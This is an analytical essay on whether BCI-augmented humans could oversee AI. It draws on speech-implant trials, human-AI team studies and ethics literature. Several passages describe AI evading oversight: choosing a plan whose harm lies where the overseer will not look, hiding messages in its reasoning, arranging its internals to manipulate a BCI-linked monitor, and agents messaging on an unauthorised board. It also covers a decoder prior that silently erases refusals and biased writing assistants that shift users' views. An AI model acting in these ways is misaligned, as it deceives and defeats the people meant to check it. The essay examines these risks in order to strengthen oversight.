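*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented speech implant, used by a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He is paralysed and can no longer speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates which sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns them into the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced about 1.96 million words at an average of 56 words a minute.

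The decoder's error rate depends on the conditions. When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, it got more than 99 per cent of words right at about 31 words a minute while he tried to voice them. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less, accuracy was 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute. In his own conversations, he rated 53.3 per cent of sentences as completely correct, corrected another 12.9 per cent himself and marked 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly, and some of the "sentences" he rated were long strings of sentences. At one bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister use, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second, a little under half the rate of their expert typist.

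The same man controls a cursor at 2.90 bits per second by imagining hand movements. Neuralink claims much higher speeds. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an account of the company's announcement on the enthusiast site Tesla North, reports that 21 people now use its implant. Several have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that the company gives for able-bodied people with a mouse, and one of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. The announcement is not a peer-reviewed trial, and the comparison with a mouse depends on the test. In a standard pointing test, the difficulty of reaching a target of width $W$ at distance $D$ is $\log_2(D/W + 1)$ bits, and throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken. Reaching a one-centimetre button 15 centimetres away in 0.8 seconds therefore counts as 5 bits per second. Tests that use a grid of targets usually credit each correct click according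 to the number of targets and deduct wrong clicks, so the same person can score differently on the two kinds of test.

Devices that need no surgery are much slower. In a 2026 study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, participants managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the interface and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse. Switching to that device would greatly slow down people who can use their hands.

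No BCI has been shown to raise a healthy person's general cognition above normal. Implant trials could hardly have shown this, because they enrol patients. A 2025 review, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, counted 29 cases of electrodes implanted in the cortex. Thirteen involved spinal cord injury, ten ALS and six a brainstem stroke, and none of the patients had working arms or legs. Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research, which analyses companies for investors. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 MIT essay enthusiastic about the medical uses of BCIs, sets enhancement aside as "speculative".

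The trials show that an implant can bring a paralysed person close to the speed of an able-bodied one. Zheng and Meister think further improvement would not take a healthy person well beyond that speed. They predict that Musk's brain, wired to a computer, would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that he could communicate just as fast by telephone.

Jiang gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from adding electrodes and improving software. More electrodes record more neural activity, and better software can distinguish more of the states in it, such as words Ana is considering or actions she is about to cancel. But Ana has to recognise and approve each of these before it counts as something she has said, and she can do that only so fast. Software that completes her intentions would reduce the number of approvals, but the result would be less her own.

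Putting information into the brain is even harder to speed up. Jiang compares a skill such as playing the piano to a settled coordination between brain, hands and instrument, which the player reaches by making and correcting errors. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not work unless it also fitted the second person's hands. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge. Ana would want that kind most, because she would like to know everything about pumps.

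### The cyborg horse

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, rejects the first premise. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race against Ford's Model T. A horse with enough machinery in it might in principle match the fastest racing car, but even with a twenty-year head start, nobody would have built such a horse before the car or at about the same time, because improving an animal is harder than building an engine from scratch.

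Whether Ana can keep up depends mainly on whether her implant exists, and works on healthy people, before the AI she is supposed to follow becomes too advanced for her. Merge Labs talks about a timescale of decades, and the trials described above are still restoring lost abilities. Advanced AI might speed up neuroscience, which could close the gap quickly. But the city would then be relying on an AI to redesign the brain of the person who is supposed to check the AI.

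MIRI also points out that screens already send information from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into what the user already believes and knows how to do, and scientists are still far from understanding how the brain stores any of that. Keyboards and mice are likewise hard to beat for giving a computer instructions. Even if an implant let Ana download experience and run ten computers at once, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while running a million computers.

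niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, puts the objection in terms of growth. This pseudonymous writer argues that a BCI multiplies a person's speed by a constant, so that if Ana becomes twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, she is back where she started. The argument is easy to quantify if AI capability grows exponentially, as Kitamura assumes in his model, in proportion to $e^{kt}$. Multiplying human ability by $c$ then delays the moment when AI overtakes it by

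$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln c}{k}.$$

If AI capability doubled every year, an implant that made Ana twice as able would delay her falling behind by one year, and one that made her ten times as able would delay it by about three years and four months. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. Still, they suggest that augmentation would have to be very large, or repeated often, for her to keep up throughout her working life.

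A comment on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* (2023) similarly predicts that the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for at most "a few weeks or months", because AI research would advance rapidly while brains stayed much the same. Like Zheng and Meister, the commenter places the bottleneck in human thinking speed rather than communication.

Genetic enhancement is slower than implants. As the same commenter explains, much of the variation in people's cognitive abilities arises while the brain is first developing, so changing the relevant genes in an adult may do little. Parents would instead have to choose or edit embryos. A child conceived this way in 2027 would turn twenty in the late 2040s, and would still need an education before working as an intermediary. Genetic enhancement therefore matters only if advanced AI takes decades to arrive, or if governments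 hold it back for that long.

Zheng and Meister write that engineers designed roads, bridges and junctions for creatures that process 10 bits per second. Once no humans drive, engineers could rebuild them for machines that process kilobits per second, and people would be wise to keep off the roads, "just as snails should avoid the highways". niplav adds that the weaker partner limits what a human and an AI can do together. Once the human is the weaker partner, a company or city that removed its human could outperform one that kept her. Part of the human's delay would come from translating the AI's reasoning, which might use concepts that have no human equivalent.

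This argument is convincing for jobs that require fast decisions. If the city's AI rebalances the power grid every second, Ana can't take part. But a rationing scheme may run for six months, and residents lose little if its approval takes a week. The AI's owners don't have to accept its proposals as fast as it thinks, unless a rival city would gain by accepting them sooner. Ana might therefore remain useful as an interpreter or negotiator long after she had become too slow to be the overseer who must decide at night whether to halt the substations.

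### Checking an answer

A defender of intermediaries can reply that Ana, unlike MIRI's horse, is not in a race. A vehicle inspector does not have to run as fast as a car. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and if the city's AI finds the plan, Ana only has to tell whether it is bad.

Formal proof is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language that a small program checks line by line against fixed rules. An AI's proof may be millions of lines long and use ideas nobody has had before, but checking it doesn't require understanding them. A person still has to make sure that the theorem states what she actually cares about, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use to her. Some practical problems are similar. A water rota might have to supply every district on two nights out of three, never close two hospitals' mains at the same time, and stay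 within the pumps' limits. Finding such a rota may take an enormous search, but a clerk with a spreadsheet could check a finished one against all three conditions in an afternoon.

The clerk, however, has no implant. The city can do mechanical checks without augmenting anyone, so such cases support human oversight of AI but not augmented intermediaries.

Long plans with hidden effects are at the other extreme. Suppose the AI proposes lowering the water pressure at night to save electricity. The plan meets every condition the council set, but low pressure can let dirty groundwater seep in through cracked pipes, and in the third year people in the old districts fall ill. To reject the plan in time, someone would have had to think of the cracks unprompted, because they were on no list and the first evidence of harm was the illness itself. Finding the flaw in such a plan can take as much knowledge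 as devising it, and perhaps more if the planner wants to hide it. An AI with aims of its own could choose, from the many plans that pass inspection, one whose harm lies where Ana is unlikely to look.

She might do better by inspecting the AI's reasoning as well as its plan. niplav suggests that a person connected through a BCI might follow an AI system's thinking in real time and notice undesirable thoughts, such as an attempt to hide messages in its reasoning. niplav also warns that a system that knew enough about psychology and her tools could arrange its internal workings so that the tools displayed something designed to manipulate her. If the connection could also write to her brain, the system might influence her more directly.

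Ana is best suited to checking answers that fall between the rota and the cracked pipes. A layperson cannot check these answers, but someone with an exceptional memory and a great deal of knowledge could see their faults. An example is a contract in which clause 40 implicitly cancels clause 3,112. Nobody knows how many such answers there are, or whether they become more or less common as AI improves. An ordinary expert with good software can already check some of them, so the case for augmentation depends on the others.

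One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* proposes, much as Yudkowsky does, that enhanced people help align the first very capable systems instead of trying to keep up with later ones. They would finish that work before the city needed anyone to negotiate with its AI for years.

### The cyborg period

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's LessWrong post *Cyborg Periods* (2023) suggests that each kind of work goes through three stages. At first people outperform AI, then a human and an AI together outperform either alone (the "cyborg period"), and finally AI does best by itself. The timing differs from one kind of work to another, so people might still improve an AI's diplomacy years after they had stopped improving its chess.

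Chess has gone through all three stages. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men consulted computers. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it against grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at managing the machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake.

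Evidence from other tasks suggests that for many of them the cyborg period is short, or that people are bad at exploiting it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, all from before mid-2023. On average, the combination did better than the human alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to fall short of the better one when the task was to make a decision, and to do relatively well when it was to create something. Results also depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right and the AI 73 per cent, but the people could not tell when to defer to the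 AI, and together they reached only 69.

Studies with newer language models show the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using their usual methods. Users often left out important details when describing the case, and sometimes failed to pick up the right answer when the model gave it. Those models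 are now well out of date, but the errors arose in the conversation, so a stronger model would not automatically remove them.

A simple calculation shows why a cyborg period ends even if the human gets no worse. Suppose Ana notices 80 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and puts them right, but also mistakenly overrules 5 per cent of its right ones. When the AI errs in 300 cases out of 1,000, she repairs 240 and spoils 35, a large gain. When it errs in 10 cases out of 1,000, she repairs 8 and spoils about 50. With an AI error rate of $e$, her involvement helps only if

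$$0.80\,e > 0.05\,(1 - e),$$

that is, if the AI is wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time. An implant that cut her false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would lower the threshold to about 0.6 per cent. So augmentation could prolong the cyborg period, provided it improved her sense of when the machine was wrong. Faster reading or typing alone would leave the threshold where it was.

None of these experiments used augmented people, and in all of them everyone wanted the same right answer. The city also worries that the AI is competently pursuing something the residents don't want. Ana might be worth having even if she spoiled fifty good decisions but stopped one that would have poisoned the reservoir. An average score would miss this because it counts every error equally. But people could use the same argument to defend an intermediary who only did harm, unless someone could show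 that she had caught or would catch the rare disaster.

### Reading what the machines write

Before Ana can overrule anything, she has to know what the AI systems are doing, and the volume of their communication is already a problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. If these averaged 100 words each, reading all seven million words at 250 words a minute would take about 467 hours, or nearly twelve weeks of full-time work. This may be an underestimate, since Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, and a single file of computer code can run to thousands of words.

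A reader ten times faster would need about 47 hours, which is still more than a working week for one incident. No existing device lets anyone read 2,500 words a minute with full understanding. Ten ordinary readers could split the messages and finish in the same 47 hours, without surgery. Ana's advantage over them would be that she had read every message herself, so she might connect a remark in message 312 with a file that appeared 60,000 messages later.

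If she had only one eight-hour day, she could read about 17 per cent of the messages at ten times the normal speed, while an ordinary reader could read less than 2 per cent. If she chose messages at random, she would have roughly a one in six chance of reading the one that revealed the plan. To do better, she would have to let an AI system decide which messages she saw.

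## When a person and an AI act together, whose words are they?

An AI system that chooses which messages Ana reads influences what she knows. If another system helps turn her brain activity into speech, it influences what she says. The second premise of the argument for intermediaries is that her words and decisions are still her own.

### From a brain signal to a sentence

Speech implants work because the neurons that would have moved a paralysed man's lips and tongue still fire when he tries to say a word. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* explains that recent systems decode this activity into phonemes, the basic sounds that make up words. The signal is noisy, so the system produces probabilities, and a language model helps to pick the sentence by estimating which strings of words are more likely. The language model can be quite simple. The one that makes the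 final selection in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) considers only four words at a time.

*Decoding the decoder* (2026) describes a version of this last step in which each candidate sentence gets three scores. The first measures how well the sentence matches the phonemes the decoder predicted, and the second measures how probable its phonemes are given the brain recording. The third comes from a separate language model and measures how plausible the sentence is as language, so it would be the same whoever was wearing the implant.

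Suppose Ana tries to say "We can't accept that", but the end of "can't" is faint in the signal. "We can accept that" sounds almost the same and is just as fluent. The two sentences get nearly equal scores based on her brain activity, so the language model picks the one people are more likely to say.

Leading speech implants typically depend on this kind of help. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, built a decoder without an external language model for a person with ALS. On recordings not used in its training, it got 23.80 per cent of characters wrong, mostly because it misplaced the breaks between words. With a language model's help, the implant user described in the previous section got more than 99 per cent of words right when repeating set sentences. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure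 the language model's contribution exactly. But text with nearly a quarter of its characters wrong would be hard to use.

A language model doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), lists a 2023 system that decoded silent attempts at speech at a median of 78.3 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The system got 25.5 per cent of words wrong even with a language model. A language model also makes errors harder to spot, because the wrong words can form a fluent sentence, such as "We can accept that", instead of a garbled string of letters.

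*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. A device is technically accurate if each stage, from recording to synthetic voice, correctly represents the one before. It is semantically accurate if the result is what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy, because the device's language model adds material that was not in the signal.

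Semantic accuracy is also hard to assess because people often begin a sentence with what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions". A speaker may firmly intend to disagree but find the words only as she goes. Ana might intend to object to the night-time water cuts, and the device might produce either "We have concerns about the cuts" or "We reject the cuts". Both fit her intention, but in a negotiation they commit the city to different things. Ana would have chosen between them herself if she were speaking with her own voice, but with the implant, the model may determine which one she says.

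This problem will grow if decoders aim at meaning rather than exact words. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that the text on a screen can be a word-for-word transcript, a choice from a list or a reconstruction of the general sense. They expect the field to move from commands and language towards meaning, and eventually to two-way exchange between brains and machines. A device that takes less from the user's attempted words has to supply more of the wording itself. In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov (2026) proposes putting language models in this role, between brain data and its use in society, and lists risks to mental autonomy among the drawbacks.

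### Copilots for movement

Devices that control movement also fill gaps in the signal. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA tested an AI "copilot". Participants wore a cap that recorded electrical activity through the scalp, and a decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilot inferred what the participant was trying to do and helped complete the movement. According to a co-author quoted in Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, it used the decoder's output, the history of the person's control, and information about the task and its surroundings, such as video of the arm.

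UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test with four people, one paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set places on a table. All four were significantly faster with the AI copilot. The paralysed man moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not finish without it.

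Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who assessed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), said the patient's cursor control was almost four times better with the AI copilot. He called the study a preliminary proof of concept. It had one patient and no control group, and the tasks were not meant to resemble daily life. Fernández also thought the copilot helped "without taking control away from the user".

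That seems fair for these tasks, because the participant wants the block in a particular place and probably doesn't care which route the arm takes. But the tasks also suited the copilot, because a person can have only a limited number of goals with eight targets or four blocks. Someone who wanted to stop halfway, or to knock a block off the table, might have found the copilot less helpful.

Maslen and Rainey argue that in movement, what matters most is that the user chooses the goal, while in speech people also care how they reach it, since the choice of words is much of what they are expressing. A speech device may therefore have to be slower to leave the user enough control. The copilot study supports letting a machine guide Ana's hand to a switch, but gives little support for letting one choose the wording of her offer to the city's AI.

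### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Some implant users already let a chatbot write for them. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink device, has ALS and cannot speak. He wrote in a post on X that he was typing "straight from my brain", but the post contained several dashes of a kind common in chatbot prose. Smith had asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to turn text he supplied into full answers. Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, quotes his explanation to *MIT Technology Review*: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

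Smith also uses a chat app in face-to-face conversation. He told Fox News (*Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*) that the app listens to what people are saying and offers him replies, using Grok and an AI copy of his old voice. Sometimes the idea comes from the app. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith chose that suggestion and later praised it as creative and funny.

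Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, announced a similar feature in 2024 using OpenAI's models. NBC San Diego carried an interview with Mark, a 64-year-old user with ALS who could still talk at the time. He picks from several suggested replies instead of typing word by word, and one or two clicks give him most of a sentence. He was impressed by how often the suggestions matched what he would normally say, including the occasional swear word. Synchron's chief executive, Thomas Oxley, said the feature preserves Mark's autonomy because he can still make choices.

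Synchron says that it does not share users' brain data with OpenAI. This protects Mark's privacy, but it also means the suggestions come from the conversation and other context, and he uses his brain signals to choose among them. If none of them suits him, he can type his own reply, but that takes far more effort than a click. A menu like this makes it harder to say something unexpected, even when the company behind it doesn't want to influence anyone.

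Some people facing the loss of speech want the language model to learn from their own words. For *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues interviewed 15 people with neurodegenerative diseases and surveyed 51 online about hypothetical cases. Participants connected this personalisation with identity, privacy and the health of their relationships. A model trained on Ana's letters would at least suggest things she might say, though its suggestions would be slow to reflect changes in her views.

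Neither Smith nor Mark seems to feel that a machine has taken over his voice. Their judgement deserves considerable weight, since Smith would otherwise have to say much less. But Smith claims responsibility, which Maslen and Rainey separate from ownership. Responsibility depends on the part someone played in producing a message, and ownership on whether the content represents her well enough that she endorses it as hers. A mayor who signs a letter without reading it is responsible for it, but the letter may not express the mayor's views. The residents need Ana both to accept responsibility for what she tells the AI and to express her own judgement in it.

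### When context outweighs the signal

A device can misreport a decision even when every part of it works as designed. Suppose the city's AI proposes a rationing scheme and Ana must accept or refuse it. Her brain signal favours "refuse" by 3 to 1, meaning that a signal like this is three times as likely when she intends to refuse as when she intends to accept. Her assistant has seen her accept most schemes of this kind, so before reading the signal it puts the odds at 9 to 1 for "accept". Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the two:

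$$\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{3}{1}.$$

The device announces that Ana accepts, although the signal pointed the other way.

The calculation is correct, and if the 9 to 1 estimate is right, Ana does mean "accept" in three out of four cases like this one. The problem appears over many decisions. Suppose she wants to accept 900 of 1,000 proposals and refuse 100, and the device reads a signal that is right three times in four. A device that used only the signal would be right 750 times. It would correctly report 75 of her refusals but turn 225 of her acceptances into refusals. A device that also used context would always answer "accept", so it would be right 900 times but report all 100 of her refusals as acceptances.

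Real signals vary in strength, so a clear refusal would survive. If the signal favoured "refuse" by 90 to 1, the final odds would be 10 to 1 for "refuse". But the method discounts Ana most when she departs from what the assistant expects, and the city sent her largely for those occasions. For Mark, who is texting his daughters, fewer errors overall may be well worth an occasional wrong reply. But an intermediary whose refusals disappear is worse than having none, because the residents believe that someone is checking.

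A designer could reduce the problem by collecting more evidence before a binding answer. If the noise in each reading were independent, two readings at 3 to 1 for "refuse" would exactly cancel the assistant's expectation, and a third would make the odds 3 to 1 for "refuse". Asking Ana to confirm would also help, provided her reply did not pass through the same context model, which would assign a high probability to her confirming. These precautions take seconds that an overseer halting the substations at night may not have.

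### A test of authorship

Two questions give a rough test of whether a message is the person's own. Would the message have changed if she had meant something else? Would it have changed if she had meant the same thing and only the AI model or other helper had been different? The message is clearly hers if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

A dictionary passes the test easily. If Ana looks up a synonym for "postpone", a different dictionary might give her another word, but she would still be asking for a delay.

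The case of a human speechwriter is less straightforward. The speech changes if the mayor decides to oppose the scheme instead of supporting it, but a new speechwriter would also write different jokes and perhaps different arguments for the same position. Most people accept that the position is the mayor's and the phrasing partly the writer's, so the test has to specify which part of a message matters. The carrots fail the model question, since another chatbot would probably have suggested another present, but Smith's friend asked for ideas and got a good one. In Ana's work the commitments matter, including small differences such as "concerns" versus "reject".

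With a good decoder and a clear signal, the words follow the user's intention, and replacing one competent language model with another makes little difference. The device in the Bayes example fails both tests. It would have announced the same thing if Ana had meant to accept, and it would have announced a refusal if its prior odds had been even.

Ana's message also has to follow what she intends, not just what her brain does. Erler and Müller ask whether an automatic thought that a person barely controls could trigger a command. If so, proving that a command began in Ana's brain would not prove that she had decided anything. One safeguard is to require the user to turn the system on deliberately. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system for decoding silent speech that starts only when the user thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The phrase shows that the user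 meant to start speaking, but it can't show that she meant each word that followed.

The hardest case is an assistant that also shapes what its user wants. After a year of its briefings, Ana sincerely favours rationing by price. She passes the test, because her message would change if she changed her mind, and she would give the same answer tomorrow if an engineer replaced the assistant tonight. Yet with a different assistant over the past year, she might have favoured equal shares. To account for this, the model question would have to cover the period in which she formed her intention, but then nobody would pass completely, because teachers, friends and newspapers shape people's intentions too. The assistant differs from these influences in degree, because it is present at every decision, other people cannot see what it tells her, and one company may control it.

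### Suggestions that shift opinions

Experiments suggest this kind of influence can take less than a year. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest continuations favouring one side. Writers could ignore the suggestions, but those with the assistant were about twice as likely to write a post agreeing with it. The opinions they gave in a survey afterwards had also moved towards the assistant's side.

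Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on roughly 2,500 people in all. The topics included the death penalty and fracking, on which many people already have firm views. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, even when they were told before or after writing that the assistant was biased.

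These were short sessions with members of the public, who had nothing at stake. Ana would be an expert negotiating over her own city's water, so she might be harder to sway. But she would work with her assistant every day, and its suggestions might reach her as options for her next sentence, which she could easily mistake for her own thoughts. The most worrying result for the proposal is that the warnings failed, since training Ana to recognise bias would be a natural way to protect her. The experiments didn't test whether such shifts build up into a lasting change in a person's values.

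### A mind with a supplier

A defender of hybrids can use the extended mind thesis to object that these worries treat the assistant as something outside the person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998), compared two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, so they concluded that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. Their principle is that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens outside.

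If Ana's implant is as reliable and as readily available as Otto's notebook, its suggestions might be her own thoughts. Asking whether the words came from Ana or the device would then make no more sense than asking whether they came from Ana or her left hemisphere.

The comparison with Otto's notebook is weaker than it looks, because Otto wrote the entries himself and believed them when he did. Clark and Chalmers noted this prior endorsement but were unsure whether it was necessary for the entries to count as his beliefs. An AI system produces sentences that its user has never considered, so if prior endorsement is necessary, much of the output isn't hers until she has considered and endorsed it.

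Otto's notebook also isn't designed to steer him towards a particular museum, but Erler and Müller warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. Musk controls the companies that make Smith's implant and chatbot and the one that runs the platform where he posts, which shows how such interests can overlap. Tangermann asks whether Musk could be influencing Smith's answers. He gives no evidence of this, but points out that it would be hard to tell because Smith cannot speak.

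Even if the device counted as part of Ana's mind, a company could still revise that part on its own schedule. The extended-mind argument may therefore be a better reason to protect implants from interference than to trust their output. The residents want to know whether anyone outside Ana can change her answer, and that doesn't depend on where philosophers draw the boundary of her mind.

### A duty of loyalty

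Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose borrowing the idea of a fiduciary from law. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interests of someone who depends on her and cannot easily check her work. They argue that the AI in a BCI is in an even stronger position, because users cannot observe how it interprets their brain signals. It might eventually intervene within milliseconds, before the user knows that anything has influenced her choice.

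They want such systems to owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality. Developers would build these duties into the technology through training and a "guardian model", backed by legislation, oversight bodies and company governance. The danger is mostly in the future. They acknowledge that present systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts, and that even a decoder trained on hours of a cooperative person's brain scans only paraphrases. But two-way devices are already on sale, including the headbands they cite, which monitor the brain during sleep and respond with sound.

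A duty of loyalty would forbid the nudging that Erler and Müller describe. It would not by itself help in the Bayes example, where a loyal device makes its best guess at the user's decision and announces the wrong one. The duty of care might help if regulators took it to mean that a device must check with the user again before giving an answer with serious consequences.

These duties are owed to the user, which creates a further difficulty when the user is an intermediary. An implant loyal to Ana would help her pursue her own interests more effectively, even if they conflicted with the city's. The residents might ask for an implant loyal to them instead, but one that steered Ana towards the city's wishes would fail the authorship test, and there would be little point in sending her for her judgement. Confidentiality would protect Ana's thoughts, but it could also keep the residents from seeing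 the recordings that would show whether the device had followed her signal.

All of this assumes the device keeps working as it did when Ana received it. Many implants rely on wireless connections and software updates, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that someone who compromised an implant could steal brain data or change how it stimulates the brain. It calls for every update to be logged, open to independent audit and reversible. Erler and Müller would hold manufacturers liable when a malfunctioning device causes harm through no fault of the user, but liability applies only after the harm has happened.

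Whoever controls the software could lose Ana's weaker refusals by changing the assistant's prior odds from even to 9 to 1, without putting any thoughts into her head. Each wrong answer would look like an ordinary decoding error, and Ana might notice only if she checked what the device had sent. A supplier could do this on purpose, an intruder could do it secretly, and an engineer could do it in good faith while trying to improve average accuracy. It would also undermine the safeguard of sending a second interpreter if both had implants from the same company, because one update could change both accounts at once and the residents would take their agreement as confirmation.

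## Do human values survive augmentation?

The third premise is that Ana's values stay human as her abilities grow. If the implant changed what she wants, it would be no use to the city, even if it reported her decisions perfectly.

### Starting with a mind that already cares

The best reason to believe the premise comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares ways of giving a very capable system good motives. One way is to write the motives down, but this is hard to do safely. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary on the book, John Danaher imagines a robot that is ordered never to let a human come to harm and decides to put everyone into an artificial coma. Bostrom's "augmentation" method avoids this problem by starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Ana, for example, already knows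 that the residents don't want to be in a coma, so nobody has to define harm for her.

The method could apply to implants, biological enhancement and brain emulations, but not to a newly built AI, which has no human motives to preserve. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that minds based on human brains would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they arrived before human-level AI. The post includes coarse software imitations of the brain, which are less likely to have human motives than a person with an implant. niplav suggests a spectrum from biological humans through BCI users and emulations to imitations, with imitations much less trustworthy than emulations in unfamiliar situations. Ana would be near the biological end of this spectrum.

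Bostrom himself has serious reservations, because human motivation is complicated and poorly understood and might not survive a great increase in intelligence. An imperfect emulation might preserve someone's intellect but lose part of their personality, and biological enhancement might alter a person's motives more subtly. He thinks an artificial system with a clear mathematical design might be easier to trust, because engineers could inspect it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group on the book, similarly prefers an engineered AI with years of testing behind it. But today's leading AI systems are trained rather than designed this way, so their developers cannot determine their values just by reading the code.

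Danaher adds that augmentation might magnify a person's existing flaws. He contrasts a superintelligent Florence Nightingale with a superintelligent Hitler. The city would choose someone decent, but it might not know all her weaknesses. Suppose Ana tends to believe people who speak well. On a council of thirty this does little harm, but if she alone negotiates for a million people, districts with articulate representatives may get more water.

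### Values outside their usual range

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raises a more general worry, which he calls "human safety problems". A machine-learning system that works well on cases like those in its training often does badly on others. For example, a program that learned to recognise pedestrians in daylight may miss them at night. Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness, because evolution and upbringing shaped them in a narrow range of situations. Outside that range, a person's moral reactions may be close to random.

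He illustrates this with a computer game in which seemingly conscious creatures have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter whether she saves it first, whether she intends to resume it, or whether an identical copy is running elsewhere? Refusing to shut anything down could also be wrong, because the computer might do more good running something else. Ana could face a similar question if the city's AI offered to test its rationing scheme on ten thousand simulated residents who would feel thirst. Her implant might help her understand the offer, but her feelings about thirst developed among people with bodies.

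Critics of Dai's comparison reply that people can also reason explicitly, and that human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which it evolved. Dai accepts that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other. If someone's theory of history implies that a class of people must die, revulsion may stop her from acting on it. But both can err in the same direction, and some false arguments are extremely persuasive. An implant that improved Ana's reasoning but not her gut feeling might make it easier for her to talk herself out of her revulsion, which would weaken its check on her reasoning.

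Augmented people also gain power. niplav worries that they might become "drunk with power" or be unable to cope with discoveries that overturn their picture of the world. niplav also distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, noting that many very intelligent people work on AI that may endanger everyone. If the two are separate, greater intelligence could make Ana better at pursuing a goal she ought to question. But niplav allows that wisdom may just be a matter of having met the right arguments, in which case an implant that let her consider more arguments would help.

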